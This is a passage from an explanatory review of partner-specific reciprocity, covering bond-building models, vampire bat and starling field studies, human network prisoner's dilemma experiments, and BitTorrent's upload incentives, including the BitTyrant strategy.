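When good partners are easy to find, a cooperator does better by leaving a defecting neighbour than by defecting against it. With the payoffs Santos and colleagues used, a cooperator gets −1 from a defecting neighbour. It would get 0 if it could defect against that neighbour alone, and 1 if it replaced the neighbour with a cooperator. In both cases, the defector's payoff from the link falls from 2 to 0.

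The model makes new partners unusually easy to find. The total number of links is constant, so an agent that drops one neighbour immediately gets another without having to search. If finding a replacement took several rounds, the agent would lose the benefits of a link in the meantime, and the new partner might also turn out to be a defector. An agent that stops helping a neighbour but keeps the link can start helping again if the neighbour improves. It can also avoid large losses with a new partner by starting with small investments, as some animals may do when they form bonds.

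## How do animals build bonds with particular partners?

Common vampire bats live on the blood of other mammals. When a bat comes home hungry, a roost-mate that has fed will often regurgitate some blood for it. Direct reciprocity could explain why old partners do this, since the donor has probably been fed by the same bat before. But it can't explain the first gift to a stranger, which has given nothing so far and may never give anything back.

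In 1998, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed that animals could build bonds through a strategy they called *raise-the-stakes*. An individual gives a stranger a small amount, and gives more the next time if the stranger matches it. They showed that this strategy can spread in a population where nobody helps, and that cheats can't effectively exploit it, even subtle cheats who always give slightly less than their partner.

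Some marine worms also start cautiously. *Egg-trading worms start reciprocation with caution, respond with confidence* (Lorenzi, Schleicherová and colleagues, 2021) describes a hermaphroditic species in which two partners take turns laying eggs for the other to fertilise. A single clutch can use up 38 per cent of a worm's bodily resources. Worms that responded to a partner's eggs laid about twice as many eggs in their first clutch as worms that went first. There is no evidence that these worms recognise their partners, so we can learn little from the experiment about how an animal divides its help among several partners.

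### How a bond grows

Leimar and Bshary (2024), in *Social bond dynamics and the evolution of helping*, built a model of food sharing in which each individual can have many partners and treats each one according to their shared history. A group lives in several places, such as roosts, and individuals who spend the day in the same place form a subgroup. An average individual fails to find food about one day in ten, and can then ask up to two members of its subgroup for help.

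Each individual keeps a bond strength $x$ for every partner, which starts at $x_0=1.25$. After a gift of size $u$, the new bond strength is

$$x'=x+\alpha u\,\frac{x_{\max}-x}{x_{\max}-x_0}.$$

The fraction is 1 at the first gift and shrinks towards 0 as the bond approaches its maximum. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 1.2, a gift of 0.3 adds 0.36 to a new bond, and each later gift of the same size adds less. Leimar and Bshary took the form of this rule from a standard model of how animals learn associations, such as a dog's between a bell and food. The donor's bond to the recipient also grows, so both giving and receiving create attachment. Leimar and Bshary suggest that bonds may have originated between mothers and offspring, where at first only the mother helps.

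A bond has less effect if the partners stop meeting. An individual's effective bond strength with a partner, $y$, is $x$ multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how often the two have recently been in the same subgroup. If a hungry individual has two potential donors and its $y$ is one point higher for one of them, it asks that one first 73 per cent of the time.

How much the donor gives depends on its bond to the recipient and on a running balance $w$, which is everything it has ever received from this partner minus everything it has given. For a donor in the best condition that has found food, and leaving aside its reserves on the day, the values that Leimar and Bshary use to illustrate the rule give

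$$u=h\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-8(y-1.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-4.5(w+1)}},$$

where $h$ is the most it will ever give. The first fraction is 12 per cent at a bond strength of 1.25 and 88 per cent at 1.75. The second is 99 per cent when the two are even, 50 per cent when the donor has given one unit more than it has received, and only 1 per cent when it has given two units more. A typical gift is about 0.4, so a donor tolerates a partner who is one gift behind but gives almost nothing to one who is five behind. Each balance concerns one partner only, so the model has no crosstalk between them.

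Individuals inherit their learning rate, maximum gift, sensitivity to the balance and preference for places with bonded partners. They also inherit a bonus that they add to their bond strength when they first deal with a new partner. Natural selection can change all five traits. The bonus determines whether individuals raise the stakes, because the first gift would be about 12 per cent of the maximum without it and 88 per cent with a bonus of 0.5.

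### Why helping needs a small neighbourhood

Helping evolved and considerably lengthened lives in groups of 24 with six places, where subgroups had about four individuals. The total help given and the total received within a partnership had a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that both totals rank partnerships in the same order. Some of this correlation would arise without reciprocity, because partners who spend longer together have more opportunities to help each other.

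Leimar and Bshary's comparisons between versions of the model are better evidence. In groups of two, substantial helping evolved when donors took the running balance into account, but very little evolved when they ignored it. When individuals treated all group members alike, the maximum gift evolved to nearly zero, except in groups of eight. So in all but the smallest groups, helping depended on individuals' ability to treat partners differently.

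Even with this ability, helping declined as subgroups grew, and it evolved to nearly zero in an undivided group of 24. This is partly because individuals evolve a large bonus for new partners. Befriending every newcomer quickly provides many potential donors, which is useful in the short term. But if everyone does this, losing a partner matters less, so individuals have less reason to be generous to the partners they have. An individual who gives little can still collect first gifts from 23 others in an undivided group, compared with about three in a subgroup of four. When Leimar and Bshary kept the bonus negative, so that individuals preferred established partners, notable helping did evolve. Gifts then started small and grew, as in raise-the-stakes.

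When the bonus was free to evolve, new permanent members of a group received nearly the maximum gift from the start. Caution can be a poor strategy, as an invented example shows. Suppose full help takes 8 points from the giver each round and gives the partner 24. If two cautious partners give 1, 2 and then 4 points before reaching 8, each ends those three rounds with 34 points fewer than if both had given full help from the start. With a stranger who never gives anything back, starting with 1 point instead of 8 saves only 7. Starting small is therefore better only if more than about 83 per cent of strangers are exploiters. This is true in a population where almost nobody helps, the kind that raise-the-stakes was shown to invade, but not in one where most individuals already reciprocate.

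The benefits in Leimar and Bshary's model favour generosity even more. For gifts of about 0.4, giving slightly more reduces the recipient's risk of death about eight times as much as it increases the donor's.

In another version of the model, individuals sometimes spent a few days with another group and then went home. They evolved to avoid bonds with members of other groups, and almost no help passed between groups. They still bonded readily with new permanent members of their own group, who would be around to help them in return.

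### How vampire bats treat strangers

Real vampire bats seem more cautious than the model's permanent group members. For *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (2020), Carter, Farine and colleagues caught 27 adult females at two distant sites in Panama. They introduced strangers in pairs or groups of four, and later put all the bats together in one group. In 638 trials over 15 months, they returned a fasted bat to its cage and recorded which bats groomed and fed it.

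A bat gives up much less by grooming a partner than by sharing blood, so grooming can serve as a small first investment. Among wild-caught females, 78 per cent of the possible pairs formed new grooming relationships, but only 16 per cent formed new food-sharing ones. The more a bat groomed a new partner, the more likely that partner was to feed it later. The bat groomed the partner more and more often until the partner first fed it, and then the increase stopped.

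Bats also formed new relationships faster when they had no old partners nearby. Strangers who came to share food did so after 18 days on average in the pairs and small groups, compared with 232 days in the large group. The connection between grooming and food sharing was stronger in the small cages, where all the bats were about equally close. Carter and colleagues had considered whether bats might simply groom and feed whoever is close to them, but in that case the connection should have disappeared in the small cages.

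Carter, Ripperger and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats*, found little sign that two bats can tell on first meeting whether they will get along. In 26 pairs of strangers, friendly or aggressive behaviour in the first six hours didn't clearly predict grooming or food sharing over the next ten months. In a second experiment with 20 other bats, the time that strangers spent in contact during their first day together didn't strongly predict grooming over the next four months. The first experiment's sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the results fit better with bonds growing through repeated exchanges than with bats choosing their friends at first sight.

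The bats' caution doesn't necessarily contradict Leimar and Bshary's model. The model doesn't include grooming, but Leimar and Bshary suggest that something like it may give a bond its starting value. The months of grooming in the experiment could therefore come before the point where the model starts. They also compare the merging of the two captive groups to the version of their model with visitors. This comparison is less convincing because the bats lived together for over a year, although a bat that meets a stranger can't know how long the stranger will stay.

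The model's condition on group size is easier to check. According to the review *Reciprocity* (2019), common vampire bats live in groups of eight to twelve within colonies that can have more than 2,000 members. These groups are small enough for the model to predict helping, if an individual's social neighbourhood is its group and not the whole colony.

### Superb starlings that swap roles

Some reciprocity is so slow that a short study would miss it. Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60 birds, where helpers feed other birds' chicks and defend the nest. In most birds that breed this way, helpers may become breeders but breeders rarely go back to helping, so a breeder has little chance to repay its helpers. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) found that superb starlings often switch in both directions.

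Their data cover nine groups over 20 years, with two breeding seasons a year. Observers watched 410 nests, usually for two hours at a time, and recorded 563 individually marked birds as helpers. They saw reciprocal helping in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have seen it. The average time between help given and help received was 272 days.

Earl and colleagues then tested whether birds spent more time helping breeders who helped them at some other time. They counted a bird as not helping only if it belonged to the group that season and could have helped. The helping rate was 3.4 times as high in reciprocating pairs as in other pairs, or 2.7 times as high after accounting for kinship (95 per cent credible interval about 1.7 to 4.3). The total help a bird received from the group was a much weaker predictor, so the pattern doesn't seem to reflect a general tendency of birds that receive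 help to help anyone.

This is good evidence that particular pairs help each other, but weaker evidence that one bird helps because the other did. The analysis counted a pair as reciprocating even when the return help came after the help it was meant to predict. It also recorded only whether a breeder had ever helped the bird, because the observations were too sparse to measure how much.

Earl and colleagues could detect reciprocity only because their study was long. When they repeated the analysis on parts of their data, three breeding seasons were enough to detect a preference for relatives, but detecting reciprocity took at least 27. After ten years, they would have found that the birds favoured their kin, but no clear sign of reciprocity.

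The average starling group had between 13 and 41 members. In Leimar and Bshary's model, helping disappeared in an undivided group of 24, and some starling groups were larger than that. But a group has at most seven breeding pairs, so a helper chooses among only a few nests at a time. Starlings also help for reasons that the model leaves out, including kinship.

### Could kinship or shared interest explain it?

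An animal that helps a relative also helps copies of its own genes, so helping can evolve even if the relative never helps back. Kinship matters in both species. Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, found that food sharing among wild bats depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate. *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk* (Carter, Wilkinson and Page, 2017) reported that bats also favour relatives more when helping seems risky.

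Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, fasted 20 captive bats one at a time over two years. The bats were all equally familiar with each other but differed in relatedness. The help a bat had received from a partner predicted its gifts of food to that partner better than relatedness did. Of the pairs that shared food, 64 per cent were unrelated, compared with the 67 per cent expected if bats had no preference for relatives.

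Among the starlings, a rise in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with a 76 per cent higher helping rate. But on days when a bird could help either a relative or a non-relative at the nest, it helped the non-relative about 40 per cent of the time. The evidence for reciprocity comes mainly from immigrants. Among males who stayed in the group where they hatched, Earl and colleagues couldn't separate reciprocity from kinship. Females who stayed never bred, so no other bird could return their help at a nest.

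Shared interest is harder to rule out. An animal may benefit from keeping a partner alive even if the partner does nothing in return, which biologists call *pseudo-reciprocity*. Starlings survive better in larger groups, so a bird could gain by helping to raise anyone's chicks. But that benefit would give it no reason to prefer one unrelated breeder over another, and the birds preferred particular non-relatives much more strongly than they would have if they had helped at random.

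Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, found that relationships formed in captivity predicted which vampire bats met while foraging in the wild. If meeting a familiar bat makes foraging easier, a bat might also feed its partner to keep a good foraging companion alive.

Leimar and Bshary turned off reciprocity in their model's groups of two and concluded that reciprocity mattered more than the partners' dependence on each other's survival. To run a similar test with real animals, researchers would have to prevent one partner from giving and see whether the other then gives less. Carter and Wilkinson wrote in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* that the case for reciprocity in bats still needed such a test, and Carter and colleagues repeated the point in 2020.

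Earl and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers played recorded calls to make particular dwarf mongooses seem more watchful for predators. Other group members groomed those animals more later the same day. This shows that mongooses respond to an individual's help within hours, but it doesn't show that starlings do so over several seasons. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) consider the debate about reciprocity in animals unsettled and note that biologists increasingly look for other explanations.

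### A few strong bonds or many weak ones

An animal with limited food and time can't form close bonds with every other animal in its group. If it relies on one partner, it may go hungry when that partner dies or finds no food. In *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2015) tested the effect of losing a partner. They fasted 14 females before, during and after a period in which they prevented some of each female's past donors from feeding her. Females got less food when a past donor was unavailable than when a different bat was unavailable, so other bats didn't fully make up for the missing donor. Females that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors and received more food.

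This suggests that many weaker bonds are useful insurance, especially where partners often disappear. But Aubier and Kokko's model in *Volatile social environments can favour investments in quality over quantity* (2022) showed that frequent loss of partners can favour fewer, stronger bonds, the opposite of what they expected.

In one model of food sharing, each individual that has fed sets aside 100 small packages of food for particular others, without knowing who is hungry. Each hungry individual sends out 100 requests, without knowing who has food. Food changes hands only when a package and a request match. Individuals direct more packages and requests to partners they have exchanged food with before. They also inherit a tendency to deal with strangers, and a stronger tendency eventually leads to more but weaker bonds.

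The chances of starvation below are calculated from the model's baseline formula. They assume a group of 500 in which one in ten individuals fails to find food, and established partners whose packages and requests match exactly.

| Where a hungry individual can get help | Chance of starving that day |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% |
| From 499 strangers, when everyone gives and asks at random | 19% |
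| From one established partner | 4% |
| From ten established partners | 0.6% |

Having ten partners is much safer than having one, but a young individual has no established partners. It can soon gain a reliable one by returning to the few individuals who have already helped it. If it deals with many strangers instead, most of its requests fail and no bond grows quickly. In Aubier and Kokko's simulations, individuals who focused on a few partners survived better when young, and those who spread their efforts survived better when old.

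A volatile environment shortens lives, so fewer individuals live long enough to benefit from a broad network. Selection therefore favoured focusing on fewer partners when individuals died more often by chance, failed more often to find food or were less often available to help. It also did so when they sometimes forgot a past relationship. Aubier and Kokko think people expect the opposite because they imagine losing a friend but not dying themselves.

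Field studies can have a similar bias, since researchers can observe only surviving animals. The model is therefore compatible with evidence that a broad network helps established adults, such as the evidence from the bats. Aubier and Kokko also discuss macaques that formed more relationships after a hurricane devastated their population. They regard this as a flexible response to one extreme event. Their model doesn't cover such responses because its individuals keep the same tendency for life.

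Individuals in Leimar and Bshary's model give newcomers nearly full help, while those in Aubier and Kokko's model give strangers little, especially in volatile environments. A likely reason is that in Aubier and Kokko's model, every package set aside for a stranger leaves one fewer for a friend. In Leimar and Bshary's model, individuals give only when asked, and helping a newcomer reduces what they can give to others that day but not later.

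Aubier and Kokko also fixed the total amount that each successful individual offers, so helping can't die out even in a group of 500. Their model can show how animals should divide a given amount of help among their partners, but not whether they would keep helping at all in a group that large.

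## How do people divide cooperation among their partners?

People who can treat each partner differently usually do. In laboratory experiments, they mostly cooperate with partners who cooperate, defect more against those who defect, and leave uncooperative partners if they can. The effect of this freedom is easier to study in people than in animals because researchers can control which choices people have. However, the experiments described here all use the prisoner's dilemma, where only the partner benefits from cooperation, so they test the 2010 model of Do and colleagues only indirectly. In that model, investors also benefit from their own work.

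### One choice for all neighbours

In many experiments on networks, each person makes one choice per round, and it applies to all their neighbours. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses a large experiment of this kind. In one part, 625 people each had four neighbours on a square grid, while the other part used a network where some people had many more neighbours than others. The players didn't know how many rounds there would be. Cooperation started at about 60 per cent and fell to about 35 per cent on both networks.

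In models where agents copy successful neighbours, the pattern of links matters a great deal. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) replaced the copying rule with the behaviour that people had shown in experiments. Some people mostly cooperate, some mostly defect, and others are "moody conditional cooperators", who cooperate more readily when more of their neighbours do, but mainly if they cooperated themselves in the previous round. With this mixture, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks and in a population without any network.

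A person who has to treat all neighbours the same way can't stop helping a defector without also hurting the neighbours who cooperate. Being able to cut links helps the person single out the defector. *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) compared fixed networks, networks that changed at random every round, and networks in which people could change their own links. Cooperation remained high only if people could change their links often. They tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so people who defected lost good partners. In the model of Santos and colleagues, cooperators also won only if links changed fast enough.

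### A separate choice for each partner

Fehl (2011), in *Experimental and theoretical investigations of the emergence and sustenance of prosocial behavior*, reports an experiment with 200 students at the University of Göttingen. Half played with one partner, and the other half played with three, making a separate choice for each. All played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. Each player got 25 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 40 cents, and the cooperator lost 10. Cooperating therefore cost a player 10 to 15 cents and was worth 35 to 40 cents to the partner.

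People cooperated 72 per cent of the time when they had one partner and 55 per cent when they had three. Standard theory predicts the same rate in both cases, because the payoffs in one game didn't depend on the other games.

Fehl then ranked each person's three relationships by how often that person had cooperated in each. Ranking creates some differences even if a person treats all partners alike, because one relationship will still come out on top. The last column, calculated for this report, shows what the ranking would produce if every choice were a random draw with a 55 per cent chance of cooperation.

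| Relationship | Observed cooperation | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative | 71% | 63% |
| Middle | 57% | 55% |
| Least cooperative | 37% | 47% |

The gap between the best and worst relationships is 35 percentage points, more than twice what random choices would produce. This is reasonable evidence that people treated their partners differently. Fehl also reports that 79 per cent of people cooperated a different number of times with each of their three partners, but this is much weaker evidence, since random choices would produce about 71 per cent.

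According to Fehl, people with three partners cooperated about as often in their best relationship as people with a single partner did (71 and 72 per cent of the time). But this compares the best of three relationships with an average one. The most cooperative of three people with one partner each would probably cooperate more than 72 per cent of the time. Having three partners may therefore have reduced cooperation even in the best relationship.

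It isn't clear why, but Fehl thinks the most likely explanation is that a secure income from one reliable partner tempts people to exploit someone else or to give up on a defector more quickly. She thinks it unlikely that one relationship consistently influenced another, because a person's three relationships turned out so differently. Occasional influence could still have played a part, since it wouldn't make all three relationships alike.

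Confusion is a less likely cause. The students had unlimited time and could take notes. In a similar experiment where people could have up to nine partners, about 90 per cent later correctly identified everyone they had and hadn't played with. Their estimates of how often a partner had cooperated were off by only about 11 per cent on average. But a person who remembers who defected may still punish someone else for it, and in Reiter and colleagues' model this has the same effect as confusion.

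People with one partner and people with three both roughly followed generous tit-for-tat. They usually continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation and sometimes forgave a defection. People with three partners seemed slightly less willing to try cooperating again after mutual defection, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Over the 30 rounds, cooperation increased among people with one partner. Among people with three, it increased in their two most cooperative relationships but stayed between 30 and 40 per cent in the least cooperative one.

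### When people can also leave

In another experiment, Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, gave 200 students three partners each and let them make a separate choice for each partner. The payoffs and the number of rounds were the same as before. Half of the students kept their partners throughout. The others could end any relationship after each round, and got a new partner at random from others who also needed one.

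People who had to keep their partners cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Those who could leave cooperated about 73 per cent of the time (calculated here from the average numbers of cooperating and defecting pairs that Fehl reports). Part of this difference was already there in the first round (60 compared with 48 per cent), before anyone had left, so the prospect of leaving or being left seems to have made people more cooperative.

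People mainly ended relationships with partners who defected. In Fehl and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of ending a relationship were about 32 times as high if the partner had just defected. People tried to end about half of their relationships after the first round but only 11 per cent after the last.

One theoretical model suggested that people who can choose separately how to treat each partner might do better to keep a defector and defect in return, because a new partner could exploit them again. The experiment gave participants little reason to do this. Nobody could have more than three partners, so a defector took a place that a cooperator could have filled. Having no partner also paid nothing, the same as mutual defection. Keeping a defector and defecting in return would become more attractive if finding a new partner took time or money.

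Cooperators gradually formed groups in which a person's partners were also partners of each other. Nobody could see who their partners' other partners were, so they didn't form these groups on purpose. Relationships between two cooperators lasted, while people in other relationships kept getting new partners until they found a cooperator. By Fehl and colleagues' measure, a person who always cooperated was in such groups about twice as much as one who cooperated half the time.

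Sohn, Choi and Ahn (2012), in *Core-periphery Segregation in Evolving Prisoner's Dilemma Networks*, gave people more freedom to choose their partners. They ran four sessions with 150 subjects in total at Korea University. In each of 20 rounds, subjects could propose a game to up to 20 others, and two people played if each had proposed to the other. Subjects then decided separately for each partner whether to cooperate. A subject with $k\geq1$ links paid $4.4(k-1)^2$ points per round in the low-cost sessions and twice as much in the high-cost ones. A fifth link, for example, added about 31 or 62 points to the cost.

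Over the first 19 rounds, subjects cooperated an average of 60 per cent of the time in the low-cost sessions and 76 per cent in the high-cost ones. There were only two sessions of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance. Cooperation fell to 21 per cent in the twentieth round, which subjects knew would be the last.

Cooperators ended up in a densely connected core, with defectors loosely attached around it. A link had a 96 per cent chance of continuing into the next round if both partners had cooperated, 21 per cent if only one had, and 14 per cent if neither had. Defectors often left even cooperative partners to look for others to exploit. They earned more than cooperators at first, but less later because few people would play with them. Some then tried to cooperate but couldn't get into the core, because the cooperators there already had enough partners.

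Although subjects could treat their partners differently, Sohn and colleagues found that the core formed mainly through the choice of partners. The people who cooperated most in one round had usually cooperated most in the round before. People seem to have sorted themselves into cooperators and defectors more than they adjusted their behaviour to each partner.

Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, found that letting people change some of their links in a network increased cooperation even on the links that nobody could change. This is difficult to explain if people manage each relationship independently.

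### What separate choices add

| Experiment | People | Rounds | Choices | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 625 | Not known to players in advance | One for all four neighbours | Fell from about 60% to 35% |
| Fehl, one partner | 100 | 30 | One partner | 72% |
| Fehl, three partners | 100 | 30 | Separate for each | 55% |
| Fehl and colleagues, fixed partners | 100 | 30 | Separate for each | 48% |
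| Fehl and colleagues, changeable partners | 100 | 30 | Separate, and can leave | About 73% |
| Sohn and colleagues, low link costs | 75 | 20 | Separate, and choose partners | 60% |
| Sohn and colleagues, high link costs | 75 | 20 | Separate, and choose partners | 76% |

On fixed networks, people cooperated more when they could choose separately for each partner than people did by the end of the grid experiment. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in size, payoffs and number of partners per person.

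A better comparison varies the choices within the same study, as Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) did with 2,675 participants in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*. They found that under some realistic conditions, people on fixed networks cooperate as much as people who can change their links. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, this happened when people on fixed networks could direct their choices at particular neighbours. The ability to treat partners differently can therefore make up for being unable to leave them.

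Both groups in the experiment by Fehl and colleagues could treat their partners differently, but the group that could also leave partners cooperated much more. We can't tell why the two studies got different results, because they differ in too many ways. In both, cooperation does well when people can respond to a defector without harming their other partners, whether by leaving the defector or by no longer helping it.

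### Do people behave like the agents in the 2010 model?

Do and colleagues suggested testing their model in laboratory experiments where people interact over a computer network. None of the experiments above tests it, although Fehl and colleagues cite it as one of the few models that let agents treat partners differently. People in these experiments can only cooperate or defect, whereas agents in the model can invest any amount. More importantly, each game in the experiments has its own costs. In the model, all of an agent's collaborations draw on the same limited resources, which is why the agents' total investments become equal. Sohn and colleagues included a cost that rises with the number of links, but it didn't depend on how much a person gave to each partner.

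It is still possible to compare some of the results with the model's predictions, as long as we don't read too much into them.

**Equal total investment.** People differed widely in how much they cooperated in total. In the experiment by Fehl and colleagues, among people who could leave their partners, the most cooperative person cooperated in all 90 choices and the least cooperative in at most six. Nothing in the experiment would have made a self-interested person's total match anyone else's, so this inequality isn't evidence against the model.

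**Well-connected people contribute less to each partner.** In Fehl's experiment, people with three partners cooperated 23 per cent less often with each partner than people with one, but 2.3 times as often in total. The model gives similar figures with the example values from earlier sections. An agent in a network where everyone has three partners invests 18 per cent less in each partner than an agent in a pair does, but 2.4 times as much in total. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since other values would give different figures and the experiment had no shared cost.

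Within a single network in the experiment by Sohn and colleagues, however, people in the well-connected core cooperated more than those outside it. A partner who never cooperates is worthless in the prisoner's dilemma, so people have to cooperate to keep their links. In the 2010 model, a busy agent can keep its partners while doing little, because the partners benefit from their own work on the joint project. This difference is also why unreciprocated links can last in the model but rarely lasted in the experiment.

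When a partner cuts back, the model predicts that people will work less if the collaboration is weak but more if it is well developed. In the experiments, people generally responded to defection by defecting or leaving. They had no reason to cooperate more, because a player's own cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can't replace a partner's.

A proper test would let people divide their effort freely among several joint projects, with an S-shaped benefit from each project and a cost that rises faster and faster with total effort. Participants wouldn't all need to be able to work with each other, because Do and colleagues expect the totals to become equal even if they can't.

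If people do equal total amounts of work, they might be following the payoff-climbing rule, or they might simply think equal work is fair. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by doubling the cost of effort for some people. With the quadratic cost that Do and colleagues used in their simulations, those people should do half as much total work as others in their cluster if everyone follows the payoff-climbing rule, but the same amount if everyone follows a norm of equal work.

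Researchers could also have a computer program play one partner in a well-developed collaboration and gradually reduce its effort. Someone who cares only about their own payoff should then work more, while someone who plays tit-for-tat should work less. This would test how people respond to a given benefit curve, but not whether real friendships or business partnerships have S-shaped benefits, because the researchers would have chosen the curve.

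## Has partner-by-partner reciprocity worked between computers?

BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files, has used partner-specific cooperation on a large scale since the early 2000s. Users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a single server, and each user's program decides separately whom to upload to. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues counted over 300,000 internet addresses using it within 48 hours in April 2006 (*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, 2007).

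BitTorrent tests whether self-interested users keep cooperating when their programs reward each partner separately. Like the laboratory experiments, it doesn't directly test the 2010 model of Do and colleagues, because uploading helps only the partner, as cooperating did in those experiments.

### The fastest few and one at random

In *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, Cohen (2003) explains the rule he designed. The file is split into pieces of about a quarter of a megabyte, so each participating computer, or *peer*, can upload the pieces it has while it downloads the others. A central computer gives each new peer a random list of other peers but does not control which peers upload to which.

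Every ten seconds, a peer ranks the others by how fast they have sent it data, averaged over the last 20 seconds. It uploads to the fastest few, four by default, and temporarily refuses the rest. Every 30 seconds, it also picks one peer at random to upload to, however little that peer has sent.

The ranking keeps good partnerships going and ends bad ones quickly. Ten seconds is long enough for a new connection to reach full speed, so peers don't waste capacity by constantly switching partners. Earlier versions of BitTorrent used the long-term balance of what two peers had given each other, much like the bats in Leimar and Bshary's model. Cohen dropped this because it performed badly. The value of a connection changes too fast for past exchanges to predict it well.

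Without the random choice, two fast peers that had never exchanged anything would each wait for the other to begin, like the two co-authors in Baumann's model. Newcomers would be worse off, because they have no pieces to offer and so can't earn a place in anyone's ranking. Random uploads give them their first pieces. They also help a peer that has lost its partners. If a partner has sent nothing for over a minute, the peer stops uploading to it except as a random choice, and often uses the open place to try another peer.

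### Peers of similar speed find each other

In *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems* (2007), Legout, Liogkas and colleagues had 40 computers download the same 113-megabyte file at the same time. Thirteen could upload at 20 kB/s, fourteen at 50 and thirteen at 200. A *seed*, a peer that already has the whole file, uploaded at 200 kB/s. Each peer could upload to four others at once, its three fastest partners and one random peer.

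Over 13 runs, peers uploaded mainly to others in their own speed class, although no program had information about the classes. The fast peers finished in about 650 seconds on average, soon after the earliest possible time, and the slow ones took much longer.

Some of the partnerships were one-sided. Slow peers spent about 502,000 seconds in total uploading to medium peers they had chosen by rank, while medium peers spent only 274,000 seconds uploading to slow peers they had chosen by rank. A likely reason is that peers split their capacity equally among their partners, so a slow peer can offer each partner 5 kB/s and a medium peer 12.5 kB/s. When a medium peer picks a slow one at random, the slow peer ranks it highly and uploads in return, but 5 kB/s is rarely enough for the medium peer to keep choosing it.

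The clusters disappeared when Legout and colleagues used a slower seed (100 kB/s) with 39 downloaders. Most peers then finished at about the same time, however much they uploaded. Reciprocity can reward a peer for uploading only while its partners have pieces it needs, and the seed released new pieces so slowly that the fast peers soon had every piece released so far and needed nothing more from one another.

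The first experiment also made it easy for clusters to form, because all the peers joined at once, stayed until they had the file and kept the same upload limit. In real use, peers come and go, and very fast ones are rare. Piatek and colleagues estimated from their measurements that a peer with a capacity of 6,400 kB/s would transfer over 4 gigabytes before finding enough partners at least as fast as itself. A file of typical size would finish downloading before then.

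### Giving each partner just enough

Levin, LaCurts and colleagues (2008) argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* that BitTorrent's rule works as an auction, although it resembles tit-for-tat and Cohen called it a variant. Peers use their uploads to bid for a place among those another peer serves, and that peer divides its capacity equally among the winners. A peer therefore does best by bidding just enough to come last among the winners, whereas the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate fully.

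In a model that Piatek and colleagues based on their measurements, a peer that sends each partner 100 kB/s could cut that rate to 15 kB/s and reduce its chance of getting something back by only 1 per cent. A further cut to 10 kB/s would reduce the chance by about 40 per cent.

Piatek and colleagues wrote a program, BitTyrant, that looks for this threshold separately for each partner. It estimates how much it must send to each partner and how much it gets in return, then serves those that give the most per unit sent until it runs out of capacity. It sends 10 per cent less to a partner that has uploaded to it for three rounds, and 20 per cent more to one that fails to upload in return. For example, if a partner requires 14 kB/s, an offer of 15 would fall to 13.5, the partner would stop uploading, and the offer would rise to 16.2.

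BitTyrant was compared with a standard program in 114 real groups of downloaders, with both limited to uploading at 128 kB/s. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast in the median case, and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the downloads.

If all peers use BitTyrant, download times depend on whether the fast peers keep uploading with the capacity it saves them. In tests on 350 computers, downloads became faster on average when all peers still uploaded as much as they could. Piatek and colleagues then limited the fast peers to 100 kB/s, beyond which uploading more brought them little. Slow peers now took 733 seconds on average to download, compared with 314 in a test without this limit. Even peers with a capacity of 100 kB/s took 190 seconds instead of 108.

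BitTyrant also weakens both halves of Cohen's rule. Partnerships become less stable because each program keeps testing how little it can give, and newcomers have to wait for capacity that nobody else can use.

Legout and colleagues call BitTorrent's incentives effective, while Piatek and colleagues say they aren't robust. Both can be right, because people who upload more finish downloading sooner if everyone uses the standard program, but someone who changes the program can upload less and still finish sooner. Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent worked well mainly because a minority of fast peers uploaded more than they had to and most people didn't try to cheat. Their evidence for this is strong for the programs of 2006, but later versions may behave differently.

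### Giving in proportion to what each partner gave

The threshold disappears if a peer divides its upload in proportion to what it received from each partner in the previous round. This is the *proportional response* rule. If $W_i$ is peer $i$'s upload capacity and $e_{ij}(t)$ is what it sends to peer $j$ in round $t$, then

$$e_{ij}(t+1)=W_i\,\frac{e_{ji}(t)}{\sum_k e_{ki}(t)}.$$

Suppose peers A, B and C can upload 100, 80 and 40 kB/s, and each starts by splitting its capacity equally between the other two. In round 1, A receives 40 kB/s from B and 20 kB/s from C. B provided two thirds of this, so in round 2 A sends B two thirds of its 100 kB/s.

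| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sends B | 50 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 70 |
| A sends C | 50 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 30 |
| B sends A | 40 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 70 |
| B sends C | 40 | 22.9 | 16.8 | 10 |
| C sends A | 20 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 30 |
| C sends B | 20 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 10 |
| A receives in total | 60 | 79.4 | 86.9 | 100 |
| B receives in total | 70 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 80 |
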